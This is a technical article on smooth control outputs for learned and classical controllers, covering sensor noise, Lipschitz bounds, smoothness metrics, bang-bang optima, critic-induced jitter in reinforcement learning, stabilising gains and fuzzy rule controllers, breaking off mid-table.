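# Smooth control outputs under sensor noise and distribution shift

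## Noise, decision boundaries and measures of smoothness

In control engineering, a controller is a device or program that repeatedly turns sensor readings into actions. Examples include a thermostat, a program that keeps a car in its lane, and a neural network that drives the joints of a walking robot. Each action changes the system being controlled, the sensors measure the change, and the controller uses the new readings to choose the next action. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Smooth control is the problem of keeping the actions from jumping when the system has barely moved.

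A learned controller's policy is the function that maps sensor input to action. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. A training program lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, gives each step a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) point out in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that the standard form of this training does not account for smoothness, so a policy that shakes the motors can get as high a return as one that moves them gently.

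The policy receives an observation, which is the true state of the system plus sensor noise. Some researchers deliberately add such noise to the simulator. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, trained a four-legged robot with artificial errors in its measurements of orientation, velocities, joint angles and foot contacts, so that the policy would still work on real hardware.

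Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a policy receives in use and those it received in training. Sensor noise is a mild case if the policy was trained in a simulator with perfect sensors. A situation that never occurred in training is a more severe case. When Christmann and colleagues lifted their robot off the ground or flipped it over, policies without smoothing tended to produce sudden bursts of high-frequency oscillation.

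### A steering rule with a threshold

Suppose a steering rule outputs −1 (steer right) when the measured position is left of the lane's centre line and +1 (steer left) when it is right of the line. The line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the action switches. Suppose also that the car is actually 0.02 m right of the line, and that each position reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

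A reading has the wrong sign when its error falls below −0.02 m, which is 0.4 standard deviations below zero. This happens with a probability of about 0.34. Two successive actions differ when exactly one of the two readings is wrong, so the probability is 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.45. At 50 readings a second, the action switches between full left and full right about 23 times a second for a car that has not moved, which engineers call chattering.

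The reversal rate here depends on offset and noise only through their ratio. At 0.10 m, or two standard deviations, the rate drops to about two reversals a second, and at 0.15 m to about one every seven seconds. A better sensor narrows the band around the line where reversals are frequent but doesn't eliminate it, and the controller's job is to steer the car into that band. These rates assume that errors are independent between readings. Errors that persist from one reading to the next, like those of a miscalibrated camera, would cause fewer reversals but keep the car steadily in the wrong place.

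A slope can replace the jump, so that the output is twice the measured offset in metres and reaches ±1 at half a metre. The sign of the action still flips about 23 times a second, but the average change from one action to the next drops from 0.90 to about 0.11, because commands near the line are close to zero whichever sign they have. The correction is also weaker, at 0.04 for the car's true offset compared with 1 under the threshold rule.

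A policy can learn a threshold that nobody programmed. Mysore and colleagues trained several learning algorithms on a one-dimensional tracking task with no noise, where the best policy is a straight line. The learned policies were close to a two-valued switch.

### Steepness and direction

The slope of 2 in the gentler rule is its gain, the strength with which the action responds to a change in the measured state. The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to any function. For a policy μ on some region of inputs, it is the smallest number K for which

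$$\|\mu(x_1)-\mu(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs in the region. In other words, K is the largest ratio of output change to input change found there. Taken over the whole input space the constant is global, and taken over a neighbourhood it is local. The sloped rule has a global constant of 2 per metre and a local constant of 0 beyond half a metre, where the output has hit its limit. The threshold rule has no finite constant on any region that contains the line. Readings one millimetre either side of it give a ratio of 2 / 0.002, or 1000 per metre, and closer readings push the ratio as high as one likes.

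Neural networks built from the usual parts are continuous and have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region, but they can still be very sensitive to noise. The function tanh(100x) rises continuously from −1 to +1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 100 per metre, yet with position errors of 0.05 m it behaves almost exactly like the threshold rule. How much noise affects the output depends on its size multiplied by the Lipschitz constant.

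A small Lipschitz constant everywhere limits the sharp responses that some situations require. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, report that researchers moved from global to local constants for this reason, but that specifying the right constant in advance for each of the many neighbourhoods is infeasible. Computing the constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays practical as the network grows.

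With several inputs and outputs, the local slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J(o), whose entries give how fast each action component changes with each input component at the observation o. Its norm ‖J(o)‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches a small input change in any direction. For a differentiable policy on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm in the region.

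The direction of an input change matters because a physical system does not move in all directions at once. A policy is spatially smooth if it has low sensitivity to small input changes in any direction, and temporally smooth if its actions differ little between successive time steps. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) links temporal smoothness to low sensitivity along the path that the inputs follow over time.

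A policy can be temporally smooth without being spatially smooth. For example, the sloped steering rule could take a further input c, the sideways tilt of the road, and output 2x + 40c. On a flat test track with perfect sensors, c stays at zero and the actions are as gentle as before. But if the tilt sensor errs by 0.01, the action moves by 0.4, ten times the correction needed for the car's true offset. A real tilt of the same size would have the same effect. A recording from the flat track would show neither problem.

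### Motion and noise as sources of change

Ahn and colleagues separate these effects with a short derivation, using a noise model from Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*. Write the observation as o = s + ε, the true state plus noise, and the action as a = μ(o). By the chain rule,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = J(o)\,\frac{ds}{dt} + J(o)\,\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}.$$

The term with ds/dt is the change in action that the system's own motion causes, and the term with dε/dt is the change that noise causes. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and a matrix stretches no vector by more than its norm. Hence

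$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \left\|J(o)\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \|J(o)\|\,\left\|\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right\|.$$

The asymmetry between the terms is deliberate. Training data record which way the state moves, so a method can reduce sensitivity in just that direction, and that is temporal smoothness. The direction of the noise is generally unknown, so the bound has to allow for the worst one, and keeping ‖J(o)‖ small in every direction is spatial smoothness. Applying the same worst-case step to the motion term gives a bound of ‖J(o)‖ ‖ds/dt‖ on that part, and a looser bound on the whole:

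$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \|J(o)\|\left(\left\|\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \left\|\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right\|\right).$$

A small Jacobian norm therefore ensures both kinds of smoothness by damping the response to input changes in every direction, including directions the task depends on.

Song and colleagues identify observation noise and policy non-smoothness as the two fundamental causes of fluctuating actions. The noise term contains their product, so noise causes little fluctuation if either the policy is flat enough or the sensor is accurate enough.

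Even under the gentle, sloped rule, sensor noise can change the steering much faster than the car's motion does. If the car drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s, the motion term is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 units of steering per second. Successive sensor errors, 0.02 s apart, differ by about 0.07 m (the standard deviation of their difference), a rate of about 3.5 m/s. Multiplied by the gain of 2, this gives about 7 units per second, some 35 times the motion term.

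Independent errors have no true derivative, because doubling the sampling rate doubles dε/dt, so for such noise the formula applies only to differences between successive readings. The formula also fails for the threshold rule, whose Jacobian is zero everywhere except on the line, where it does not exist. For very steep policies, the Lipschitz inequality is safer to use because it covers finite steps. In a closed loop, the terms also affect each other, because an action disturbed by noise moves the real system, which changes ds/dt a moment later.

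Ahn and colleagues trained unsmoothed policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When they added uniformly distributed errors to each input, of up to half that input's normal standard deviation, the average return fell from 2658 to 1343.

### The smoothness score and its blind spots

Comparing controllers requires a number computed from the recorded actions. Earlier work had looked for isolated peaks in the frequency spectrum of the action signal, but Mysore and colleagues found that neural network controllers did not always have any, since their signals sometimes contained sizeable components all across the spectrum. (The chattering steering rule is like this too. Its independent errors spread evenly over all frequencies up to 25 Hz.) They proposed a smoothness score instead:

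$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

A Fourier transform splits the action signal into n frequency components, where M_i is the amplitude of component i, f_i is its frequency and f_s is the sampling frequency. The highest resolvable frequency is f_s/2, so the factor 2/f_s turns each frequency into a fraction of that maximum. Lower scores mean smoother actions. With a sampling frequency of 50 Hz, a component at 25 Hz counts 25 times as much as one of equal amplitude at 1 Hz.

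The score's inventors describe it as a mean weighted normalised frequency, but the formula does not divide by total amplitude, so doubling every action doubles the score. The inventors also warn against comparing scores between different problems, and published scores vary widely even on the same problem. For unsmoothed PPO on a standard pendulum task, Mysore and colleagues report about 0.009, Christmann and colleagues 0.77 and Ahn and colleagues 0.47. Differences in training are unlikely to explain a factor of 80. Each group's code probably scales the amplitudes differently, and if so, scores can be compared only within the same study.

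A more basic problem is that the measure ignores whether the actions control the system well. A constant action has no component above zero frequency, so it scores a perfect 0 whatever it does to the system. A steering rule stuck at +1, for example, scores 0 even if it drives the car off the road. The measure can also penalize useful actions. A car that swerves once to avoid an obstacle scores worse than one that holds its steering constant and hits it, because the swerve adds high-frequency amplitude.

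Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, encountered both errors with a simpler measure, the average size of the change between successive actions. Their agents had to follow a moving target, and rewards closer to zero meant better tracking.

| Target path | Training | Average action change | Average reward |
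|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine wave | No penalty | 0.29 | −16.6 |
| Cosine wave | Penalty on action changes | 0.09 | −20.7 |
| Square wave | No penalty | 0.15 | −14.3 |
| Square wave | Penalty on action changes | 0.14 | −18.6 |

On the cosine wave, the agent with the penalty looked three times as smooth but tracked worse. On the square wave, which requires jumps, the penalty worsened tracking but barely changed the measure of smoothness. Lee and colleagues also note that average change cannot distinguish a zigzag from a steady ramp with steps of the same size, although only the zigzag is jitter.

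Other measures have different blind spots. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports both the frequency score and the average action change, and finds the frequency score more sensitive to small high-frequency components that are hard to see in a plot of the actions over time. *Athena-WBC* (2026), on whole-body control of humanoid robots, divides action power above 8 Hz, which it treats as jitter, by total action power between 0.5 and 25 Hz, so that the measure does not depend on amplitude. This ratio was 0.063 for a policy trained without smoothness penalties and 0.009 for a baseline controller, but dropping the penalties also improved tracking. These numbers are of little use without a measure of task performance.

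### What abrupt actions cost

Jitter in control outputs increases motor wear, heat and electricity use. The clearest measurement comes from a quadrotor drone that Mysore and colleagues flew with several controllers. Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tuned its rewards heavily for smoothness in simulation, drew an average of 22.87 amperes. Policies trained with a direct penalty on action differences drew 4.86 amperes but followed the pilot's commands less closely, with an average error of 9.28 degrees per second against Neuroflight's 5.19. A conventional PID controller (a classical rule that combines the present error with its accumulated past and its trend) had an error of 5.01 degrees per second and drew 8.07 amperes, so most of Neuroflight's current seems not to have improved its accuracy.

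Jitter can also cause a loss of control. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) reports that rapidly changing actions made simulated characters move jitterily and could make their feet chatter on the ground. Ahn and colleagues saw a more complete failure on a real robot arm, which had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target and hold it there for one second. An unsmoothed policy succeeded every time in simulation but on only 3 of 36 targets with the real arm, because the hand oscillated too widely to stay close. A policy trained with a penalty on changes between successive actions succeeded on 26. Neither policy was trained under randomised conditions, which probably made the drop from simulation to the real arm larger than it needed to be. When the tolerance was tightened to 5 cm, the smoothed policy succeeded on only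 6 of the 36 targets.

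## Why learned controllers react steeply, and how steep they need to be

Jitter is harmful, but the best policy for a task is sometimes steep. Some rewards are maximized by a policy that switches abruptly between outputs, and some physical systems require the best policy to jump even when the reward is smooth. Other policies are steep because the training algorithm's estimates are wrong. The cause matters because smoothing a policy that ought to be steep makes it worse at its task.

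### Rewards that make extreme actions optimal

Suppose a motor has to move a trolley from rest at one point on a track to rest at another in the least possible time. The best control is full force forwards for half the distance and full force backwards for the rest, because using less force at any moment would make the trip slower. Engineers call a control that is always at one of its limits bang-bang control.

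Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out when this happens. They consider a state s and an action a between −1 and 1 that enters the dynamics linearly, with a reward r for the state and a cost c for the action:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad \text{maximise } \int_0^T \big[r(s) - c(a)\big]\,dt.$$

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, implies that the best action at each instant maximises σa − c(a). Here σ = pᵀg(s), and the vector p gives the future reward gained per unit change in each component of the state. So σ is the future reward gained per unit of action.

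| Action cost c(a) | Best action | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 if σ > 0, −1 if σ < 0 | Bang-bang |
| \|a\| | 0 if \|σ\| < 1, otherwise ±1 | Bang-off-bang |
| a² | σ/2, cut off at ±1 | Gradual |

With no action cost, σa is a straight line in a, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. The action therefore flips whenever σ changes sign, however slowly σ is moving. If σ stays at exactly zero for a while, the principle leaves the action undetermined. A cost of a² turns the line into a parabola with its peak at σ/2. With a smaller cost of 0.01a², the peak is at 50σ, so the action runs from one limit to the other as σ goes from −0.02 to 0.02, almost as abruptly as with no cost.

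Many benchmark tasks don't penalize actions. Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, and only two of the eight had an action penalty. They trained PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2 both with the usual Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve, and with policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action component. The policies limited to extremes generally scored about as well.

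There were few exceptions. On a task that penalized force, the extreme-only policy swung a pole up and balanced it, but kept incurring the penalty because it used full force even to hold the pole still. SAC with extreme actions also did worse on the pole tasks, and DreamerV2 did badly on a finger-spinning task that was already difficult for its Gaussian version.

The Gaussian policies could output moderate actions, but they often output actions at the limits. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained students that could use only extreme actions to copy finished Gaussian policies, and the students did well on every task except humanoid walking. So the similar scores are not due only to the wider exploration that comes with extreme actions.

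Penalizing the size of actions and the differences between them reduced the switching and gave a simulated walker and a four-legged robot smaller, smoother actions. However, the gaits became only slightly more robust to sensor faults, and the four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward. When the reward was sparse, meaning that the agent received none until it was already doing fairly well, a penalty on action size could prevent learning altogether. Gaussian policies then reduced the penalty by barely moving and ended with a return of zero, while extreme-only policies, which could not choose smaller actions, still solved the tasks.

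Seyde and colleagues also tested trained policies with noisy, delayed and dropped sensor readings, and found that the extreme-only policies held up about as well as the Gaussian ones. They suggest that the inertia of the simulated bodies averages out the switching. That would preserve the return, but the switching would still wear a real motor, and these benchmarks don't measure wear.

### Jumps caused by contact

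A robot's foot can push against the ground but cannot pass through it. Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, show that one-sided constraints like this generally make the best policy nonsmooth. Their example is a simulated two-legged body viewed from the side. Its tilt determines which foot touches down or lifts off first, and its legs push with different forces depending on which feet are on the ground. Two nearly equal tilts therefore lead to different sequences of forces if they lie on either side of the tilt where the order of the feet switches.

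In the landing task, the controller chooses leg forces to bring the body to a desired angle, minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on squared force. The final angle and the best force both vary continuously with the initial tilt, with a kink where both feet land at once. In the take-off task, the controller chooses a torque on the body. When one foot leaves the ground, the leg force changes abruptly and delays the other foot's departure. As a result, the final angle and the best torque both jump as the initial tilt varies. Only the take-off policy has an infinite Lipschitz constant, because the landing policy's slopes are finite on both sides of its kink.

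The cost formulas in both tasks are smooth, so the kink and the jump come from the dynamics. Banjanin and Burden built the example to show this effect, using leg forces that switch at contact, but the nonsmoothness persisted when they changed the model's parameters.

States that lead to exactly simultaneous contacts typically fill no volume, so a robot almost never starts in one, though it may be close to one much of the time. Banjanin and Burden calculate that when n contacts change almost together in each of k strides, they can divide the states into as many as (n!)ᵏ smooth pieces, or 13,824 for four feet and three strides. The number of state dimensions stays the same as strides are added, so the pieces have to become more tightly packed.

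### Approximating a jump with a continuous network

A standard neural network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce a jump. If the best action jumps from −1 to +1 at some point, every continuous function has errors of about 1 or more arbitrarily close to that point. A larger network can narrow the band where the error is large, but it cannot bring the worst error below 1.

Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, prove that even when the best policy has jumps, the average result achieved by training converges in probability to the optimum as the network and the training sample grow. Their main condition is that, under the best policy, the state has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump at each decision time.

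The proof is difficult because the network's own errors change the states it receives later. Chen and Dang enclose the optimal policy's jumps in an open set that the optimal state enters with a probability below 1/j. The policy is continuous outside that set, so a large enough network can match it there as closely as required. If the network has so far kept the state close to its optimal course, that state also enters the set with a probability of roughly 1/j at most. The next action is therefore close to the optimal one with high probability, and because the dynamics are continuous, the next state stays close too. The argument repeats over a finite number of decisions, and j can be arbitrarily large.

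The test case was a pension from which a retiree makes periodic withdrawals. The best withdrawal rule jumps between the smallest and largest permitted amounts, and the learned policy closely matched a reference solution computed on a grid.

However, contact mechanics can break the theorem's assumption that the next state depends continuously on the current state and action, as in the take-off task, where the outcome jumps. The theorem also assumes a bounded state and a training algorithm that finds the global optimum, which ordinary gradient methods do not guarantee. Finally, it concerns average results, and in some tasks no continuous policy can succeed from every starting point.

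The theorem does not make the policies smooth either, because better approximations of a jump are steeper. Sensor noise near the jump can still flip the action, as with the steering threshold.

### Errors in the estimated value function

Steepness can also come from the training algorithm, even when the best policy is gentle. Many algorithms for continuous control are actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy, and training moves it towards actions with higher estimates. The action with the highest estimate in state s is the greedy action, a*(s).

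With a single state variable and a single action, a short calculation gives the slope of the greedy policy. At a peak inside the permitted range, the derivative of Q with respect to the action is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to the state gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial s\,\partial a} + \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\,\frac{da^*}{ds} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da^*}{ds} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 Q/\partial s\,\partial a}{\partial^2 Q/\partial a^2}.$$

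The gain of the greedy action, or how much it changes per unit change in state, is the rate at which the critic's slope with respect to the action changes with the state, divided by the curvature of the critic's peak. For example, if Q = 2sa − ½ba², where s is the state and a is the action, the greedy action is (2/b)s, so the gain is 2 when the curvature b is 1 and 100 when b is 0.02.

*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several dimensions. If the mixed derivative has a norm of at most M and the peak curves downward by at least μ in every direction, the greedy policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most M/μ.

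Lee, Kwak and colleagues then examined critics trained with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose actor outputs a single action for each state. On five of six simulated tasks, ordinary critics curved downward in every action direction in only 14–47% of the states and actions visited, so the bound often does not apply. On the sixth, a simple two-joint arm called Reacher, the figure was 100%. They also found that the direction in which the critic pushed the action turned by more than 90 degrees between consecutive time steps on 1.6% of steps for Reacher, 9% for the two-legged Walker and 36% for the four-legged Ant.

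The formula also doesn't account for larger jumps in the action. *POISE* (2026) plots the estimated value against the action at successive moments of a Hopper run and finds several separate ridges. When two ridges are nearly equal in height, a small change in state can make the lower one higher, and the greedy action then jumps from one ridge to the other. On Walker, fewer than ten of the tested states had a peak inside the permitted action range under the ordinary critic, so the greedy action was almost always at a limit of that range, as in bang-bang control.

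The best evidence that the critic causes jitter comes from changing only the critic. *POISE* adds a penalty to the critic's training and leaves the actor's update rule unchanged. With TD3, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell on all six tasks, by a factor of 5.9 on average. The importance of curvature is less certain. Across 150 critics from the other methods tested, the predicted shift of the greedy action, which accounts for curvature, had a mean rank correlation of 0.60 with the actual change in action. The change in the critic's slope alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.64.

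The choice of algorithm also affects how steeply a controller reacts. SAC trains its actor towards a spread of good actions, and the average of that spread can change gradually even when the single best action jumps. Without any smoothing, SAC had a smoothness score of 0.78 on Hopper in the *POISE* experiments, compared with 2.65 for TD3. This fits the ridge explanation, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

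### Jitter that barely affects the return

An accurate critic can still provide little training signal against jitter. Shamass (2026) calls this the flat Q-landscape problem in *ZAPS-DA*. A car's inertia averages its commands, so a jittery sequence and a smooth one with the same mean lead to almost the same states. If the reward depends only on those states, the critic assigns the two sequences almost the same value.

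Shamass argues for this mechanism but doesn't measure it directly. The closest test used a rule that accepted a smoothed command unless the critic's value estimate for it was much lower than for the original. At the strictest setting, which allowed a 2% loss in estimated value for steering, the rule accepted 98.9% of the smoothed steering commands. This is weak support because the value adds up rewards over roughly the next hundred steps, so a single poor command could easily lower it by less than 2%.

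The driving results suggest that the landscape is flatter for some actions than for others. Shamass trained a second policy to imitate smoothed versions of the first one's actions. In one simulator, the second policy crashed more often than the original in all three training runs, by 9.3, 3.3 and 2.7 percentage points. In a separate run with much heavier smoothing of the throttle and brake, it crashed in 39% of episodes, against 13% for the original, because the smoothing had averaged out sudden braking. In a second simulator, smoothing did not reduce reward. The mechanism is plausible for steering jitter, but both simulators involve driving and all the policies used SAC.

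*SmoothVLA* (2026) compares two ways of training a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. The arm's average jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) was 0.374 m/s³ after supervised training on example actions and 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning, about 7% higher. It rose in all four groups of simulated tasks. *SmoothVLA* attributes the increase to sparse rewards, which do not distinguish a smooth success from a jerky one. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because supervised training also copies whatever smoothness the examples have.

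Errors in the critic's value estimates shift the greedy action more when the value function is flatter. Suppose the true value is −½ba², so that the best action is always zero, and the critic's error adds a slope of +0.01 in one state and −0.01 in the next. The greedy action then moves from 0.01/b to −0.01/b. If the curvature b is 1, the action changes by 0.02, but if b is 0.02, it swings from +0.5 to −0.5.

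*POISE* also approximates the estimated value lost by keeping the previous greedy action. In one dimension the loss is about u²/(2b), where u is the change in the critic's slope. For the large swing this gives 0.02²/(2 × 0.02), or 0.01. The action crosses half its permitted range for an apparent gain of 0.01, although the true gain is zero.

### The least gain that keeps a system stable

If steepness came only from training errors, the smoothest controller would be the best one. Unstable systems rule this out. Let x be the deviation from a target, and suppose it grows by 20% per step when nothing corrects it, as the lean of a falling pole does. A controller measures x with an independent error ε at each step and responds with gain k:

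$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad u(t) = -k\,\big(x(t)+\varepsilon(t)\big).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t) − kε(t). The deviation shrinks on average only if 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 0.1, the deviation grows by 10% a step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. With k above 2.2, each correction overshoots so far that the deviation changes sign and gets larger.

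The minimum stabilising gain of 0.2 also applies to nonlinear policies. If a policy has a Lipschitz constant L below 0.2, two noise-free copies of the system that start at different points will move apart. Without control, the distance between them would grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, and the policy can reduce that factor by at most L. The distance therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.2 − L, which is more than 1, so at least one copy must eventually leave any bounded region.

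Within the stable range, the noise determines how closely x stays to its target. Once its variance V has settled, it is the same before and after each step. If the noise has variance v, this means

$$V = (1.2-k)^2\,V + k^2 v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{k^2}{1-(1.2-k)^2}\,v.$$

The table gives this variance for several gains, along with the typical (root-mean-square) change between successive actions.

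| Gain k | Variance of x, divided by noise variance | Typical action change, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 11 | 13.6 |

The variance is lowest at a gain of about 0.37. A gain of 0.21 roughly halves the typical action change but makes the variance five times as large, because the controller corrects errors too slowly. At a gain of 2, the controller mostly amplifies sensor noise.

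Training without sensor noise would favour the wrong gain. With perfect sensors, k = 1.2 removes any deviation in one step, so a reward that penalises only deviations would push a policy towards that gain. With the noisy sensor, the same gain produces more than three times the lowest possible variance.

The best gain also depends on other disturbances to the system. If a random push with the same variance as the sensor noise is added to x at every step, the numerator in the formula becomes k² + 1 and the best gain rises to about 0.79. With the gain still at 0.37, the variance of x would be nearly twice what it is at the best gain.

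For any growth factor a above 1, the gain must exceed a − 1 to stabilise the system. With sensor noise alone, the best gain is (a² − 1)/a, which leaves a variance a² − 1 times that of the noise. If the deviation doubles at each step, for example, the gain must exceed 1, and the best gain is 1.5, which leaves three times the noise variance. When a is below 1, the system settles even with zero gain. A training penalty on steepness is therefore much riskier for a robot that has to balance than for one that comes to rest when its motors stop.

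## Graded membership and fuzzy rules

The output of the threshold steering rule jumps because the rule treats every position as either left or right of the centre line. Fuzzy control, which dates from the 1970s, removes this jump by letting a position belong partly to several classes. The engineer specifies an action for each class, and the controller blends the actions according to how well the current position fits each class.

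### Fuzzy sets

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines a fuzzy set by a membership function, which gives every object a membership degree between 0 and 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which every degree is either 0 or 1. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, for example, Zadeh suggested degrees of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. The choice of degrees is subjective, but the calculations that use them are precise.

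Zadeh also defined how to combine fuzzy sets. An object's degree in "A and B" is the smaller of its two degrees, its degree in "A or B" is the larger, and its degree in "not A" is 1 minus its degree in A. If a car is "near the centre" to degree 0.75 and "slow" to degree 0.4, it is "near the centre and slow" to degree 0.4.

A membership degree measures how well a value fits a label, not the probability that the label is true. A car known to be exactly 0.05 m from the line can still be "near the centre" to degree 0.75. Ordinary fuzzy rules therefore do not model the sensor's errors. If they reduce jitter, they do so by making the function from reading to action less steep.

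### From rules to a single action

Zadeh gave a rationale for fuzzy control in 1972, according to the chronology in Lee (1990), *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*. Mamdani (1974), in *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant*, described a computer that ran a laboratory steam engine using fuzzy if-then rules from a human operator. Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 article, explain that they had set out to study how a person could interact with a learning controller, but the operator's rules worked far better than they had expected without any learning. A cement kiln in Denmark was using fuzzy control by 1976, and the Sendai subway in Japan by 1987.

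Take a controller with two inputs and rules of the form "if x₁ is Aᵢ and x₂ is Bᵢ, then the action is Dᵢ". At each time step it first computes the membership degree of each input in each set. It then computes the firing strength of each rule, which is the degree to which the inputs meet the rule's conditions:

$$w_i = \min\big(\mu_{A_i}(x_1),\,\mu_{B_i}(x_2)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_i = \mu_{A_i}(x_1)\,\mu_{B_i}(x_2).$$

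The minimum is Zadeh's "and", and the product is a common alternative. A rule fires if its strength is above zero.

In a Mamdani controller, each conclusion Dᵢ is a fuzzy set of actions, such as "steer gently left". The controller cuts off the top of each conclusion's membership function at height wᵢ, overlays the clipped shapes, and outputs the horizontal position of the combined shape's centre of gravity. This last step, which turns a fuzzy set into one number, is called defuzzification.

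$$\mu_{\text{out}}(u) = \max_i\,\min\big(w_i,\,\mu_{D_i}(u)\big), \qquad u^* = \frac{\int u\,\mu_{\text{out}}(u)\,du}{\int \mu_{\text{out}}(u)\,du}.$$

In a Takagi–Sugeno controller, each rule's conclusion is a formula, usually a linear one, and the output is a weighted average:

$$z_i = p_i x_1 + q_i x_2 + t_i, \qquad u^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The simplest version sets p and q to zero, so each rule has a constant output. Wu and Mendel (2019), in *Recommendations on Designing Practical Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Systems*, point out that a Mamdani controller reduces to this version if it replaces each conclusion set with a single number and then takes the weighted average. They recommend starting with constant outputs because the centre-of-gravity method takes more computation.

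Three triangular sets called left, centre and right can replace the threshold in the steering rule. Their peaks are at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 m, and each falls to zero 0.2 m from its peak. The rules' outputs are −1, 0 and 1. A car 0.05 m right of the line has degree 0.75 in "centre" and 0.25 in "right", so the action is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.25. The threshold rule would give 1.

The same three rules give different actions in Mamdani's original form. Suppose the conclusions are triangular sets with peaks at −1, 0 and 1, each falling to zero one unit from its peak. Suppose also that the permitted range is −1 to 1, which cuts the outer two triangles in half.

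| Position right of the line | Action with constant outputs | Action with clipped sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 m | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 m | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With clipped sets, the action hardly changes near the line. It also never reaches full steering, because the centre of gravity of the outermost triangle lies well inside the range. Almost all the change occurs between 0.1 and 0.2 m, where the slope rises to nearly 12 per metre.

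### How steep a fuzzy rule can be

With constant outputs, the steepness follows directly from the rule table. Between two neighbouring peaks c₁ and c₂, only two rules fire. Their triangular memberships add up to 1, so the action is

$$u(x) = \frac{c_2-x}{c_2-c_1}\,z_1 + \frac{x-c_1}{c_2-c_1}\,z_2, \qquad \frac{du}{dx} = \frac{z_2-z_1}{c_2-c_1}.$$

The slope is the difference between the neighbouring outputs divided by the distance between the peaks. The largest slope in the table is the controller's Lipschitz constant over the range the peaks span. For the steering rules it is 1/0.2, or 5 per metre.

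To compare the jitter with that of the threshold rule, we assume the same independent sensor errors, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The table gives the average change between successive actions for a stationary car.

| True position right of the line | Threshold rule | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 m | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.15 m | 0.005 | 0.24 |

The fuzzy rules cut the average change by about two thirds near the line but increase it further out. At 0.15 m, the threshold rule rarely changes its action, while the fuzzy rules multiply nearly every error by 5 and pass it on. The fuzzy rules therefore replace full reversals in a narrow band with smaller variations over a wider one. This is usually an improvement, because a working controller keeps the car near the line most of the time.

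The slope formula depends on the membership functions being triangular. Wu and Mendel recommend bell-shaped (Gaussian) membership functions, which never fall to zero and so always give a continuous output, but that output can still change steeply. For two neighbouring Gaussian sets of width σ with peaks a distance d apart, the steepest slope is (z₂ − z₁)d/(4σ²). With σ = 0.05 m and the same steering rules, that is 20 per metre, four times as steep as with triangles. As σ shrinks, the action approaches a step function with two jumps, one at each midpoint between neighbouring peaks.

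With two inputs, the rule table becomes a grid. Suppose the controller also measures the car's sideways speed, with three sets that peak at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 m/s:

| Position | Moving left | No sideways speed | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Centre | −1 | 0 | 1 |
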